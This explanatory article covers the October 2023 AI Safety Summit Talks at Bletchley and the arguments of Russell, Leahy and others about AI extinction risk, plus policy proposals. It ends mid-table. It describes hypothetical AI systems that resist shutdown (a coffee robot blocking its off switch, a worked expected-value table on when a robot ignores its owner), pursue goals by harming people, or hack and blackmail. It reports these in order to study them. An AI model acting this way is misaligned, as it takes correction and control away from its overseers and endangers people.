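# The AI Safety Summit Talks at Bletchley in October 2023, and Yoshua Bengio's Talk of May 2024

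## The event at Wilton Hall and the confusion over Yoshua Bengio

The AI Safety Summit Talks are a series of free public events on the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could pose to humanity's survival. The second took place on Tuesday 31 October 2023, from 14:00 to 15:30, at Wilton Hall in the English town of Bletchley. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and Conjecture, an AI company, ran the event. They chose the place and day because the British government was about to open the first AI Safety Summit next door, at Bletchley Park. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, headlined the programme. People often describe the event as one "with Yoshua Bengio", after the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, but Bengio gave his talk in the series almost seven months later.

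Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, who posts as Otto on the Effective Altruism Forum, announced 300 places. The registration page, Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, listed 260, with a livestream for everyone else. London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* included the livestream's address and an invitation to the Three Trees pub afterwards. Recordings later went online, but nobody seems to have published a transcript or an attendance count.

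### The summit next door

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the summit for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The museum there expected representatives of 27 countries (Bletchley Park, 2023). The guest list included Kamala Harris, then US vice president; Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission; and Elon Musk. *Countries at UK summit pledge to tackle* (2023) includes an Associated Press photograph of Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, among the delegates.

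The government's chosen subject was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a briefing for the summit by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, defines these as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this standard rises as models improve, the frontier models of October 2023 now fall far short of it.

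The organisers at Wilton Hall were worried more narrowly about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who see AI as an existential risk are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier models matter to them chiefly as steps towards AGI and superintelligence.

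Barten told prospective visitors that world leaders at the summit would discuss, for the first time, how to prevent human extinction by AI. This overstated the focus on extinction, which was on the agenda alongside many other topics. Norton Rose Fulbright found the risks under discussion "cast quite widely", from AGI threatening human existence to deepfakes. But Barten's description had some basis. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended the first day, recalled in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the summit's "narrow focus" on existential risks had lowered her expectations beforehand.

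Barten complained that "society unfortunately will not have a say in these discussions", since only 150 people had invitations. Other figures from the same days are lower. PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) put attendance at 100, including foreign representatives, and the chair of a panel at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, expected "over 100". The gathering was small by any of these counts. Margetts, who described roundtables of 35 delegates each, felt she was one of very few academics there.

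"No say" is still an exaggeration. The government had invited civil society groups as well as ministers and companies, and at least two people on the Wilton Hall programme, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, were due to attend the summit the next morning. London Futurists told its members to expect other summit participants on the panel or in the audience. The afternoon therefore gave members of the public a chance to question people who would be at the summit.

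### The organisers and their first event

Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer by training, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021. At its launch, the Observatory said it aimed to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate, a task its founders thought researchers in the field had neglected. They planned to measure success by counting articles in major news outlets that mentioned existential risk, and their first target was 25% more such articles in the Netherlands by the end of March 2022.

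The Existential Risk Observatory begins its profile on Idealist, a website for non-profits, with an estimate it attributes to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord of a one in six chance of human extinction in the next hundred years. This slightly misstates Ord's figure, which is for existential catastrophe from all causes, including AI, and so also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their future prospects.

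The Observatory ran on little money. In a later appeal for funds, Barten put the cost of an event at around $20,000, including venue, travel and working hours, and said the organisation had about five months of cash left. He also told donors that the events had helped to turn the summits' narratives towards existential risk. He gave no evidence for this in the appeal, and it is unlikely for the Wilton Hall event, because Sunak had given his speech on the summit five days earlier and the delegates were about to arrive.

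Another partner, Conjecture, is a for-profit company working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, co-founded the non-profit research group EleutherAI, which helped develop open-source models, in 2020 and Conjecture two years later, according to London Futurists' notes for a podcast episode on his work.

London Futurists, a group that holds public meetings about future technology, supported the event, and the group's chair, David Wood, moderated it. Wood had been writing about the summit since the beginning of September. In *Bletchley Park*, Wood (2023) called the summit a "super opportunity" to correct course before AI passed beyond human understanding and control, and wondered whether people would look back in two years and see a wasted chance.

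The three had already worked together once. On 10 October, the Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture held the first event of the series, "Navigating Existential Risk", at Conway Hall in London. The event began at 19:30 and was free, with a livestream. The organisers asked the speakers what the best and worst outcomes of the coming summit could be for existential risk.

Roman Yampolskiy, an associate professor at the University of Louisville, was to give the main talk, with speeches from Leahy and Sir Robert Buckland, a Conservative MP and former Justice Secretary. London Futurists also listed a panel of five and questions from the floor. Barten later reported an audience of more than 250.

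Buckland's presence linked the Conway Hall event to Parliament. No British politician appears in any of the listings for the second event, at Wilton Hall, though its panel included a Dutch government official.

### The programme on 31 October

All three announcements of the Wilton Hall event list Russell first, then Leahy, then a panel chaired by Wood, but they describe the two talks differently. Barten advertised a keynote by Russell and a talk by Leahy, the registration page listed a talk by Russell and a keynote by Leahy, and London Futurists announced a talk by Russell and "a reply" from Leahy. If the last description is accurate, the audience could expect an exchange between an academic and the head of a company, though hardly a debate between opponents, since both men wanted governments to act on the risk.

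Russell was the obvious person to put first. He had written *Human Compatible*, a book on how people might keep control of AI systems, and he spent much of that autumn making the argument in public. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary on the summit from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, says he put the case about existential risk "eloquently and powerfully" in speeches and media appearances before the summit.

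For the panel, the registration page and London Futurists give the same eight names:

- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, of the Future of Life Institute and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and an investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic
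- Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute
- Andrea Miotti, head of strategy and governance at Conjecture
- Annika Brack, chief executive of the International Center for Future Generations
- Hal Hodson, a journalist at *The Economist*
- Alexandra Mousavizadeh, an economist and chief executive of the company Evident
- Ron Roozendaal, deputy director-general for digitalisation at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations

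Tallinn, Miotti and Mousavizadeh had also been on the Conway Hall programme. Barten's announcement lists neither Tegmark nor Roozendaal, but includes "a mystery guest".

The panel was weighted towards people who already took the extinction risk seriously. Three of the eight came from the Future of Life Institute, Miotti worked for one of the organisers, and Barten's appeal lists Brack's centre among its past funders. Hodson, Mousavizadeh and Roozendaal were the most likely to bring another view. None of the announcements lists any staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose models were the reason for the summit. The event fitted two talks and eight panellists into ninety minutes, so nobody on the panel can have had long to speak.

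All of this comes from the advertised programme. Speakers drop out and organisers add names late, so the listings are good evidence of whom the organisers had booked but weaker evidence of who appeared.

There are few written accounts by people who were in the hall. The comment under Barten's announcement is a single line about the recordings. The Existential Risk Observatory arranged drinks in The Hague after the summit, where Barten was to explain what had happened and what it meant for the Netherlands. Its event page records 32 guests, but it covers the summit, not the afternoon at Wilton Hall.

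Competition from other events may be part of the reason. Margetts remembered "the prologue, official fringe, fringe of the fringe and post-fringe" around the summit. The largest of these, the AI Fringe, ran from 30 October to 3 November with its main stage at the British Library in London. It is easy to confuse with the Wilton Hall event, but the two were separate. According to Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, its organisers worked independently of the summit and wanted to include communities that such discussions had tended to leave out. Their themes included work, law, culture and climate, a much wider range than extinction alone. On the day of the Wilton Hall event, the British Library programme covered how to define AI safety in practice, and the Wellcome Collection, also in London, hosted an AI and Society Forum.

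### Where Bengio was

Bengio's name does not appear in any of the three Wilton Hall announcements or in those for Conway Hall. He could have been there only as the mystery guest, which is unlikely. The two fuller listings drop the mystery guest and add Tegmark and Roozendaal, so one of those two was probably the person Barten had in mind. It would also have been odd to leave out a Turing Award winner's name while trying to fill a hall.

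The words "with Yoshua Bengio" refer to the online event that the Existential Risk Observatory held on 21 May 2024, during the next summit, in Seoul. The announcement lists Bengio as keynote speaker. Wood (2024) thanked him in that role two days after the event, in *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions*.

The mistake is easy to make because the two events had the same organiser and moderator and nearly the same name. Tegmark and Tallinn were on both panels, and the 2024 announcement begins with a reference to the Bletchley event. Barten's appeal for funds adds to the confusion by mentioning "four debates" with leading voices "such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn", which a reader could easily take to mean that all four people had shared a stage.

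Bengio was also very visible in Britain that autumn, often beside the same people. Earlier in October he and Russell, with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened a meeting of researchers at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which carries the resulting statement on AI risk, came out on 31 October, the day of the Wilton Hall event. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all signed the statement. Bengio and Russell were not listed together on the programme in Bletchley.

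A week before the summit, Bengio had joined the Chatham House panel by video. He advised governments to begin with small steps, such as a register of the largest models, because international treaties take much longer than national rules. On 30 October, a group led by Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, publicised an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. Bengio signed it, as did Tegmark, Leahy and Tallinn. At Chatham House he had argued against waiting for a global system before taking any action, which is mostly consistent with wanting one eventually.

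The letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes an international limit on the computing power used to train a single model, with a procedure for lowering the limit over time. It also proposes a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre; access to AI models kept within safe limits; and a commission to monitor compliance. Bengio's comment in the press release was more cautious than the text he had signed. He wanted governments to agree that systems "beyond some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe", which would allow a developer to exceed the letter's limit if they could show that their system was safe.

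Bengio's connection with Bletchley that week was through the summit, which was held across the fence from Wilton Hall. At the summit, the British government named him chair of a "State of the Science" report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI.

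## Why the speakers thought AI could cause extinction

Russell and Leahy both thought that a very capable AI system pursuing the wrong goal could kill everyone as a side effect. There is no transcript of the afternoon at Wilton Hall, so the best guide to their arguments is what they said elsewhere. Russell gave written testimony to the US Senate three months before the event and explained his reasoning more fully in talks in July 2024 and February 2025. He described the same research problem throughout, so the later talks probably reflect the argument he made at the event, though their examples may be newer.

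Leahy gave his fullest statement from 2023 in a June interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Six days before the event, he appeared on a London Futurists podcast episode about the coming summit, *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy* (2023). The episode notes describe Conjecture's aim as making the arrival of superintelligence "beneficial to humanity, rather than disastrous".

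### Russell on keeping power over machines

Russell argues that people have power over other species because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people would be more powerful than people. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described his research problem as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". The word "forever" makes this very demanding, because control that failed after ten years would not be enough.

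He also thinks companies will keep trying to build such machines. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, put the minimum cash value of AGI at around $15 quadrillion, which dwarfs even a trillion dollars spent on data centres. He compared the prize to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer. He did not explain how he derived the figure, but his argument depends only on the prize being much larger than the cost.

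Russell's argument does not depend on AGI arriving soon. In the same talk, he said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be a "detour on the route to AGI". Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that in February 2025 Russell still rejected the view that AGI would arrive within a decade.

The danger comes from the machine's objective. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Russell's modern equivalent is an AI that is told to prevent climate change and does so by eliminating people, because they cause it. Greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a more capable machine can find more unwanted ways to carry out its instructions.

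Such a machine would also have a reason to resist correction. Leahy explained this to Clearer Thinking with the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot smashes through a wall, and the owner reaches for the off button. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it blocks the owner's hand. It can do this without consciousness or a will to live, as long as it has a goal and can work out that being switched off would keep it from reaching that goal.

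Russell has a separate worry about language models, which do not obviously have a fixed goal of this kind. Developers train them to imitate the writing of people who had goals, so he expects the models to acquire similar goals and pursue them for themselves. His example is the chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, which he called "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". This is more speculative than the rest of his case, because a chatbot can produce a declaration of love without having any lasting aim, simply because its training data contains many of them.

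Russell concludes that developers have to design control in from the start. An attendee reported that at Wilton Hall he contrasted "make safe AI" with "make AI safe". The same contrast became the title of a London Futurists podcast episode with him on 27 December, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI* (2023). To "make AI safe" is to try to fix whatever system the companies have already built. In his 2024 talk Russell compared this to scientists having to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity after it lands on Earth. To "make safe AI", developers would choose a kind of system that lets engineers prove things about its behaviour before anybody uses it.

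Russell illustrated the point with an invented history of aviation, in which the industry gives up on machines and breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress, get rid of the regulations and go ahead. In his view, AI companies are also resisting safety rules by saying they could not comply, and their inability to comply is their own fault for choosing a technology about which nobody can make confident statements.

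### Why an uncertain machine would accept the off switch

Russell's alternative is a machine that must act in people's interests but does not know exactly what those interests are. He describes this mathematically as an "assistance game" between at least one human and one machine. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The machine must learn this by watching the human, asking questions and noticing when the human objects.

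A small example shows why this changes the machine's attitude to its off switch. A household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants to be rid of them, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points to the owner. There is a 40% chance that the owner treasures them, in which case the loss costs 10 points. The robot's score is the owner's score, and it has three options:

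| What the robot does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Throws the papers out at once and blocks the switch | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Announces its plan and lets the owner switch it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner will stop it only when the papers matter, which is when going ahead would lose it points. A robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would expect 10 points with or without the switch, and would have a reason to disable the switch if there were any chance of the owner pressing it by mistake.

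This result assumes that the human knows better than the machine whether the action is a good one. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, letting the owner decide is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* is greater than 0.4. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, it does better to ignore any owner who errs more than 5% of the time. The robot therefore becomes less willing to accept correction as it becomes more confident, and a superintelligence might be very confident. Ignoring the owner would do little harm if that confidence were justified, but if the machine had misunderstood what people want, the off switch would fail when they most needed it.

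Russell presented assistance games as an unfinished solution. Researchers had got a version working in the video game Minecraft, where the machine figured out what a player was building and helped. He told his audience in 2024 that they could not yet replace ChatGPT with one of these systems. Real people act irrationally, disagree with each other and change their preferences under pressure, and a machine might learn to please them by manipulating what they want.

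### Leahy on systems nobody understands

Leahy also began with intelligence as the source of power: "Humans go to the moon, chimps don't." But he was much more worried than Russell about the technology that companies were already selling.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and somebody can usually explain what each part does. Leahy described neural networks as "grown". A training process produces billions of numbers that give useful answers, and nobody can say what most of the numbers mean. When his interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that "no idea" was an exaggeration, Leahy changed it to "basically no idea". He pointed out that OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT saying bad things and that users had got round its efforts within hours. He worried less about whether AI systems understand what people want than about whether they "care". He thought the problem was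 solvable, perhaps in ten years if the best physicists dropped string theory to work on it.

Leahy did not expect companies to wait that long. By June 2023 hobbyists were using AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop so that it could make plans, search the web and act on the results. People had once assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet. When Leahy started an early version of AutoGPT, the example goal on the screen was to make as much money as possible. He thought this weakened the usual answer that people could turn a dangerous system off. Companies' share prices depended on putting AI into everything, and thousands of people were running open-source models on their own machines, so there might be no single way to shut the systems down.

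To explain how this could lead to extinction, Leahy asked listeners to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, with no conscience and an instruction to maximise money. They could hack the stock market, blackmail competitors or take over a government. He disliked giving detailed scenarios because critics tend to dismiss the whole risk over one implausible detail. He preferred to compare the situation to playing chess against a champion, where you cannot predict your opponent's moves but know who will win.

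The weakest part of Greenberg's case is the step from ruthless money-making to the end of the world. He noticed this "big gap" and tried to fill it with a series of stages in which the thousand copies earn a billion dollars, pay for 100,000 more copies and build a drone army. Each stage sounds plausible, but the whole series could still be unlikely. The chess comparison also assumes that people and machines are opponents. Leahy thought so because energy, money and computing power help with almost any goal, and people are already using them.

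Leahy put the burden of proof on anyone who expected progress to stop, and predicted at least as much progress in the next two years as in the previous two. He made the same basic argument two years later on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2025).

Tegmark and Tallinn left less of a record of their views that autumn. The Future of Life Institute, to which both belonged, had issued an open letter in March 2023 warning of a "profound risk" to humanity and calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI. Russell signed it too, according to the World Economic Forum. The letter puts their institute on the same side as Russell and Leahy, but we can't tell from it how Tegmark or Tallinn thought extinction would happen.

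### Objections from around the summit

The most prominent opponent was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Shortly before the summit, LeCun told the Financial Times that the idea of AI killing humanity was "preposterous". He said that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that if it did, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, from the same period, he added that evolution gave this desire to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever without it.

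This answers the scenario in *The Terminator* well, but it is a poor answer to Russell and Leahy because their argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting to dominate anyone. The coffee robot blocks its off button because being switched off would stop it from fetching the coffee.

LeCun's proposal was closer to Russell's than his tone suggests. He wanted to hard-wire objectives into AI systems so that, "by construction", they could not break certain guardrails. Like Russell, he doubted that larger language models would lead to human-level intelligence. They disagreed about how hard the guardrails would be to write. LeCun compared writing them to making laws for people, which societies do all the time. But lawyers often find loopholes in laws, and if Russell is right, a more intelligent machine would be better at finding them.

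LeCun also expected engineers to improve AI gradually, as they had improved airliners over decades. TIME added in an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because people were still alive to investigate them. LeCun's comparison is reasonable if AI systems fail in small ways first and developers fix the causes, but not if the first serious failure is irreversible. Nobody in 2023 could show which of these would happen.

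Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a different objection. According to a commentary for the Blavatnik School of Government by Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, she argued that energy and water supplies limit the extinction risk. Data centres need a lot of both, so an AI system could not expand indefinitely.

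Wachter's own comments from that year treat AI's energy and water use mainly as a drawback. In University of Oxford's *Should we be worried about AI's growing energy use?* (2023), she complained that users do not realise how much electricity and water AI uses. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, gave an estimate of 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling a medium-sized data centre, and listed this among the harms AI was already causing. They dismissed the extinction argument on other grounds, arguing that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence.

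Shortages could slow AI development and give governments more time, but they are less convincing as protection against extinction. Leahy had noted that the human brain runs on 20 watts, so high intelligence does not in principle require a power station. A system could also become dangerous without growing forever, because it would only need to become more capable than the people trying to stop it.

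Martin, who attended the first day of the summit, called himself a "securo-pragmatist". He saw disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and military AI as largely separate problems with separate solutions, and thought all of them were manageable. He accepted that somebody should monitor existential risk, but worried mainly about how much effort it would absorb. He argued that governments had once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had given too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day.

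Other Oxford academics shared this concern. In the university's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit was ignoring years of research on existing harms, and Lulu Shi called the focus on extinction "dangerous" because it drew attention away from surveillance of marginalised groups.

One false alarm about hacking is little evidence that an alarm about AI is also false, though Martin is right that attention is limited and that the history of cyber security is a fair warning. Leahy answered people who cited past predictions of doom by saying that a turkey trusts the farmer until Thanksgiving. The separate risks may also have a common cause. If developers cannot reliably control what their systems do, the result could be a cyberattack, a biased decision or something much worse. Russell would welcome Martin's favourite principle, that engineers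 should make systems "secure by design" and be liable if they fail to.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Leahy's prediction of continued rapid progress has held up better than LeCun's belief, as TIME summarised it, that the craze for language models would soon hit a dead end. In February 2025, according to Cheng, Russell also expected a limit, because developers were running out of high-quality text to train on. Eighteen months later, Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind executive had said the technology was moving too fast for anyone to know accurately what would come next. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate how fast they are progressing, but this executive was casting doubt on other people's bold forecasts. Continued progress also counts against Mittelstadt and Wachter's view that AI was not on a path to surpassing people.

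Fast progress makes it more urgent to work out whether people can control AI. The claim that an uncontrolled system could kill everyone still rests on reasoning about machines that do not yet exist. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, cite Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades, and note that experts have reached no consensus.

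## What they asked of the summit and what it delivered

On the registration page, Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture invited people to Wilton Hall to discuss what the summit "should produce". Written accounts of the afternoon include only one relevant remark, Russell's contrast between making safe AI and making AI safe. But several speakers made requests elsewhere in the same weeks, ranging from audits of large AI models to an immediate halt to AGI development.

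The most detailed plan came from Andrea Miotti, who was on the panel, and Akash Wasil. Both worked for Control AI, a campaign group that started that October. In *Taking control* (2023), which they posted online on the afternoon of the event, they asked governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. One international laboratory would be exempt, and companies running risky projects below the cap would have to prove that the projects were safe.

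### A cap on computing power

Miotti and Wasil blame the extinction risk on "scaling", by which they mean building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Scaling takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which gives governments something physical to control. Bengio made the same point at Chatham House a week before the summit. He said that only about three companies in the world could make the chips, and that fewer than a handful of developers could train the largest systems.

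The proposed cap was 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a training run measures how much computing a model took. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

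Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just under the cap. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023, was this size. Training it on 2.4 trillion tokens would have exceeded the cap and been illegal.

| Training run or rule | FLOP | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023): 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
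| Proposed global cap | 10^24 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024): 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| US reporting threshold of October 2023 | 10^26 | 100 |

Miotti and Wasil proposed to outlaw training models as large as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time and already on sale. OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 operations put it twenty times over the cap. Even Pause AI, the group protesting at the gates of Bletchley Park, asked for less. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the group wanted a temporary pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

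On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order with a much higher threshold and a much milder rule. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results, but still allowed the runs to go ahead. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The two numbers are far apart. Bengio thought a government might want to look closely at a sale of 20,000 GPUs, the chips used for training. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what the best ones did in 2023, all 20,000 together would reach the proposed cap in about 35 hours and the American threshold in nearly five months.

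By outside estimates, the largest training run of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. In 2023 the cap would have stopped a few companies from going further, but today it would forbid training nearly every leading model.

The cap would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computing power. Miotti and Wasil recognise this, but they twice describe the trade-off backwards, warning that AGI might arrive too soon if the threshold is too low. They must mean too high, because a high threshold would let somebody build AGI legally. The risk of a low threshold is that it would hold up harmless research.

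### One laboratory above the cap

Only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, could train models above the cap. Miotti and Wasil describe it as a "CERN for AI", but its closed facilities, isolated network and security clearances make it sound more like a weapons laboratory. Because it would have no competitors, its researchers could work out how to control very capable systems before building them.

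MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for detecting an emergency, alerting the right officials and stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would practise using it. In one suggested drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

One leading country would start by adopting a national cap and drafting a treaty. Other governments would receive the treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. States that refused would face export controls on advanced chips, and possibly sanctions.

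This schedule was very optimistic, and the design also has a problem. Bengio told Chatham House that he worried about a "single point of failure", in which one country controls the most powerful AI and then elects a government that abuses it. An international consortium would spread control among many states, as he wanted, but the technology would still be in one institution. Miotti and Wasil promise democratic oversight without explaining how members would vote or what would stop the strongest member from taking over.

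### Proof of safety before training

Miotti and Wasil also wanted a "danger threshold" below the cap, but gave no figure for it. A company could train a model between the two only if it first gave regulators affirmative evidence of safety, meaning proof or strong evidence that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, MAGIC would leave developers alone.

They suggest that a company might offer evidence, for example, that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system can't deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They take the approach from nuclear power, where regulators set a limit on risk and operators have to show that they are within it.

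Nuclear engineers can do this because they know how pumps and valves fail. Miotti and Wasil admit that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If so, no company could have passed the test in 2023, and the middle tier would have been a second ban. The danger threshold would then have been the real limit on companies, so the missing figure is a serious gap.

Russell was willing to accept that result. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release about the Ditchley Park meeting, he said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio also wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training.

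The joint statement from Ditchley is a little softer. Developers would have to convince regulators that a system would not cross certain "red lines", both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. Evidence is easier to produce once training has begun, because there is something to test, but by then the possibly dangerous system already partly exists. If a system did cross a red line, its developer would have to shut down every copy immediately. The signatories also asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

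### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

The companies had a different plan, the responsible scaling policy, under which a developer voluntarily promises to add stronger safeguards as its tests reveal more dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published one in September. ARC Evaluations, a group that tests AI models, had proposed the general idea, and the British government had put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the summit's agenda. On 17 October Tegmark joked that the phrase must have come from the lobbying firm behind "clean coal".

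Miotti and Wasil mainly object that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company may keep building larger models until somebody shows that one is dangerous. Tests may miss the danger, since users often discover what a model can do long after millions of people have started using it. Even if tests reveal a danger, the company may have no way to fix it. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet know what safeguards its most advanced category of systems would need.

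They also complain that companies need not say how they would respond to a dangerous result. This is unfair to Anthropic, whose policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Their complaint about enforcement is much stronger, because a company could drop its policy if it thought a reckless competitor posed a greater danger, and it would decide for itself which competitors were reckless.

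Leahy went further than Miotti, his colleague at Conjecture. In a post that autumn, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe wrote that in "a saner world" all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that there was a more than 10% chance of everyone dying if it continued. They accused others in AI safety of agreeing with them privately while publicly supporting responsible scaling. This, they argued, told politicians that there was an acceptable way to carry on, which politicians naturally preferred to stopping.

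According to Leahy and Gabe, ARC called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated a moratorium as the most extreme option. Some readers of their post defended this sort of compromise. One argued that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if a legislature might pass that. Another asked whether most staff at the AI companies really held the beliefs that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them.

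The minimum wage comparison is a good answer to the charge of lying, at least for people who don't hide their first preference. It is a weaker defense of the policies, because a second-best option is worth supporting only if it works. Another commenter noted that Anthropic had just accepted Amazon's promise of $4 billion, which gave it a strong incentive to decide that its models had not yet reached the next danger level.

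*On the UK Summit*, a long review posted on the forum LessWrong after the summit, offered a more practical defence. The reviewer was pleased that the biggest companies, even Meta, had published safety policies at the government's request, because outsiders could now compare them and governments could turn the best parts into law. But Miotti and Wasil feared that companies would use the policies as a substitute for regulation.

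### Requests that fitted the summit better

The Future of Life Institute had written to Sunak in September, in a letter signed by Tegmark that gave Mark Brakel as the contact. The institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes a draft declaration that diplomats could have edited. Under the declaration, governments would meet again every six months, fund more safety research, require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, and monitor large concentrations of computing power. A working group would design a global agency in time for the next summit.

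The institute also wanted licences for large training runs and limits on releasing powerful models as open source. It advised the hosts to invite China, leave autonomous weapons off the agenda, and ask companies for their safety plans beforehand. It suggested that Russell speak about accidents and Bengio about misuse.

Bengio's list at Chatham House was similar. He wanted the register of large models and a licensing system that would let a government withdraw permission for an unsafe one. He argued for laws that set broad principles and leave the details to a strong regulator, like the American agencies for aviation and medicines, which can act quickly when a plane or drug proves dangerous. He called compute monitoring one of the most important rules a government could adopt, and supported an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

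### What the summit produced

Fortune (2023) reported on 19 October, twelve days before Russell and Leahy spoke, that Sunak's government had almost finished the summit's communiqué. On the day of the Wilton Hall event, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out" on what AI could offer.

The government published the communiqué, the Bletchley Declaration, on 1 November. In it, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", but did not mention extinction. The concern about control was close to Russell's. They also agreed that the developers of powerful systems have a responsibility to make them safe. The declaration is not binding, and Perrigo reported that officials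 did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

| Request | Who made it | Position on 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AGI development | Leahy | No agreement |
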